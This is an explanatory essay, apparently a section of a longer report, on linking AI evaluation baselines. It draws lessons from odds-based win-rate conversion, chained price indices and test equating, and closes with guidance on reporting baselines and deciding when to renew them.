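A change of one percentage point changes the odds more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds by 4%, while going from 98% to 99% doubles them. Subtraction gives the same difference for both steps, which is how it can produce an impossible win rate of 105%.

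A linked result is less precise than a direct one because it combines the sampling error of two measurements. If each win rate in the first row came from 500 independent comparisons, the 95% interval for the prediction would run from about 60% to 72%. With 500 direct comparisons between the system and R2, it would run from about 63% to 71%.

Collecting more comparisons won't fix a link that fails because the models are good at different things. In the next example, half the prompts are about coding and half are about writing, and the odds formula holds exactly within each half.

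| | Coding | Writing | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| System beats R1 | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| R2 beats R1 | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| System beats R2 | 98% | 12% | 55% |

The overall win rates against R1 are the same as before, but the system beats R2 only 55% of the time, not 66.7%. Evaluators can avoid this error by doing the linking separately for coding and writing and then averaging the results.

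The prediction also fails when the judge's preferences are inconsistent. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found circular preferences most often among models of similar quality, where a few points are most likely to change a ranking. Showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders, rather than in a random order, reduced circular preferences by 17% to 44%. Letting the judge declare ties made them more common.

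Evaluators who saved the system's answers don't need a prediction, because a judge can compare those answers directly with R2's. Text takes little storage, so evaluators should rarely have to rely on linking for this kind of test. Linking is still useful when the answers are gone, or when the test is interactive and the old system can't be run on it again.

### Chained price indices

Statistical offices must relink their series each time the basket changes. They calculate the old and new indices for the same period and use the ratio between them as a linking factor. In one of the IMF's examples, the old index for food and soft drinks is 119.88 in December 2017 and the new one starts at 100 that month, so the linking factor is 1.1988. If the new index later rises to 102, its value on the old scale is 102 × 1.1988, or about 122.3.

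According to the chapter, a whole year's overlap is better than a single month's, because in any given month some goods are out of season or unusually priced. In another example, the ratio between the old and new indices varies from about 0.998 in April to 1.004 in August. An evaluator who links two benchmarks through a single model takes a similar risk, because that model may be unusually good at one of them. The chapter recommends updating the basket's weights at least every five years. It also says statistical offices should tell users that the new series isn't strictly comparable with the old one, even after linking.

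An index with many links can suffer from chain drift, in which the linked series moves away from a direct comparison of the first and last dates. In this example, two prices swap and then swap back.

| | Start | After one month | After two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | $1 | $2 | $1 |
| Rice | $2 | $1 | $2 |
| Average of the two monthly price ratios | – | (2 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25 | (0.5 + 2) ÷ 2 = 1.25 |
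| Chained index | 100 | 125 | 156.25 |

Both prices are back where they started, but the index shows 56% inflation. The IMF's *Calculating Consumer Price Indices in Practice* reports a less extreme case with seven varieties of a product. After seven months, every price has returned to its starting level, but the chained index is at 106.7.

The drift in both examples comes from using the arithmetic mean to average ratios. A doubling and a halving cancel out, but the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Their geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5), is 1, so an index that uses it would stay at 100. An AI developer could make the same mistake by averaging each release's score ratios across tasks and multiplying those averages together over successive releases. If the releases alternated between being stronger at coding and stronger at writing, the product would show steady progress when there was none.

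Chaining doesn't always cause large errors. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, studied an official index that updates its weights every month. Using data from December 1999 to December 2017, it estimated that drift added 0.11% to the price change in the national index, though some narrower categories drifted more. According to the article, an index with a fixed basket doesn't drift, but the basket gradually stops representing what people buy. Frequent updates keep the basket current but risk drift.

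One way to test for drift is to add the first month's prices and quantities to the end of the series, as if the economy had returned to its starting point. Any difference between the chained index's final and starting values is then drift. Evaluators can run a similar test with reference models. If R2 beats R1 60% of the time and a third reference, R3, beats R2 60% of the time, R3 should beat R1 about 69% of the time (odds of 2.25). If R3 wins 64% of the time in a direct comparison (odds of 1.78), the chain has overstated its odds by about 27%. This check requires R1 or its stored answers, which is a good reason to keep a frozen panel even after moving to a newer baseline.

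### Equating tests with shared questions

Exam boards have a similar problem whenever they write a new version of a test. Kolen (1988) asks whether one student has achieved more than another if the first took an easier version. Equating adjusts scores for such differences in difficulty.

The simplest method is to give both versions to the same group. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, warns that people may get tired or learn from the first version. An AI model that keeps no memory between tests does neither, so evaluators can usually run several models on both versions of a benchmark. They need a less direct method when the old models are no longer available, or when comparing groups of people tested years apart.

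Test designers can include some of the same questions in two different tests to keep the results comparable. For example, two groups could each take a different 100-question test, plus 20 shared questions that don't count towards their scores.

| | Average on own test | Average on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| First group, old test | 60 of 100 | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Second group, new test | 60 of 100 | 14 of 20 (70%) |

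The second group did better on the shared questions, so it seems to be the stronger group. If its advantage on the old test would also have been 10 percentage points, it would have averaged 70 there. Its average of 60 on the new test therefore suggests that the new test is 10 points harder, and the examiners should add 10 points to the new scores. (Real methods also adjust for how widely scores vary.)

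This reasoning fails if the shared questions have become easier. Suppose the two groups are equally able, but five of the shared questions have leaked. The second group gets all five right instead of three, which raises its average from 12 to 14 and fully explains the difference in the table. The two tests are equally hard, so the examiners' adjustment gives everyone who took the new test 10 points they didn't earn.

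Moses recommends screening the shared questions for this kind of change. In the example, success on the five leaked questions rises from 60% to 100%, while it stays at 60% on the other 15. Dropping the five removes the false adjustment but leaves too few questions under the usual guideline, which Moses gives as at least 20 questions or 20% of the test. Examiners should therefore start with more than the minimum. If all 20 had leaked, screening wouldn't help, because there would be no stable questions left to compare. AI evaluators who build a new benchmark around tasks from an old public one run this risk, since all the shared tasks may have leaked together.

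A task's recorded difficulty can also change even if the task hasn't leaked. METR revised the human times for 26 tasks in January 2026, so anyone linking its older and newer results through those tasks should use the revised times for both.

*The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a Cambridge report, compared 69 equating techniques using data from 1,000 real exams because there was no consensus on which worked best in which conditions. According to Moses, different methods tend to agree when the groups are similar and scores on the shared questions closely track scores on the full tests, so choosing good shared questions is likely to matter more than choosing the formula.

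Scores on two tests can be made interchangeable only if the tests measure the same thing. Moses lists further requirements, including the same testing conditions, similarly high reliability, and a score conversion that is the same for every subgroup. An AI evaluator can check the last requirement by calculating the conversion separately for open-weight and closed models and comparing the results. New benchmarks are often designed to measure something different from the old ones. ARC-AGI-3 replaced ARC-AGI-2's puzzles with games, so a score on one has no exact equivalent on the other, even if many models are tested on both.

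### What to report

A report should give the date and exact version of every baseline, along with raw scores for the system and the baseline. Benchmark names alone are often ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 "on MATH". The score is from MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family, and was reported by the company Artificial Analysis. Their reporting format records the benchmark family, the specific benchmark and the source of the score, and has an optional field for marking a model or benchmark as superseded. For human baselines, the checklist by Wei and colleagues covers who took part and how.

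Reports should also compare the result with more than one baseline. For example, a developer whose new release scores 66 might compare it with the previous release, which scored 60, and with at least one other baseline.

| Baseline | Date | Baseline score | New release's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived panel, version 1 | January 2025 | 50 | +16 |
| Specialists without AI | June 2025 | 62 | +4 |
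| Best rival model | September 2026 | 70 | −4 |
| Specialists with their usual AI tools | September 2026 | 74 | −8 |

The developer can say that the new release scores higher than the previous one whichever baseline it uses, because subtracting the same number from both scores leaves the six-point gap unchanged. With average ratios or win rates, the comparison can depend on the baseline. Specialists outperform the system when they have their usual tools, and the report should include that result next to the claim that the system outperforms specialists. If each score is uncertain by three points either way, the differences are uncertain by about four, so we can't tell which score is higher in the two middle rows.

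Some evaluations from 2025 and 2026 already follow parts of this practice. Xu and colleagues ranked models against 20 different references, and Lu and colleagues tested five substitutes for the agents in a team. ARC Prize published a dated note when it changed its human baseline, and METR gave its revised time horizons a version number.

### When to renew a baseline

Evaluators should decide in advance what event will trigger a new baseline. Otherwise, a developer could time the change to make its results look better. A fixed schedule is the simplest rule, but the five years that the IMF chapter allows for a consumer basket would be far too long for a reference model.

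For win rates, it is better to replace the reference when it becomes too easy to beat. With 500 prompts, the standard error of a model's rating is about 16 points if it wins half the time, 26 if it wins 90% and 56 if it wins 98%. Matching the precision at 50% would take nearly three times as many prompts at 90% and 13 times as many at 98%. A leaderboard's maintainers could therefore commit to replacing the reference once half of the models released in the past six months beat it at least 90% of the time. They would also need to start replacing it when its developer announces that it will be withdrawn, so that the old and new references can run side by side first.

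Human baselines need renewal less often but cost more. If each of ARC-AGI-3's 486 testers came for one session, their fixed fees totalled about $63,000, and bonuses could have brought the total to about $85,000. One human attempt at each of GDPval's 220 public tasks would cost about $79,000. METR would need at least 624 hours of work to get three successful attempts at each of the 26 long tasks for which it has only estimated times. At the $150 an hour it first paid developers in its productivity trials, that would cost at least $94,000. None of these figures includes recruitment, staff or failed attempts. A single GPT-6 Astra run on ARC-AGI-3 cost $26,000 in one set-up, so each of these human baselines costs roughly as much as two to four such runs.

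Evaluators can save money by repeating only part of a human baseline. Testing people again on a fifth of GDPval's public tasks would cost about $16,000. With only 44 tasks in each round and a human success rate of around half, a change of less than about 20 percentage points could easily be due to chance. This smaller test is too imprecise to measure gradual drift, but it could reveal a large shift in what people can do. An evaluator could run it every year and repeat the full baseline when it shows such a shift, or after a fixed number of years if it doesn't.
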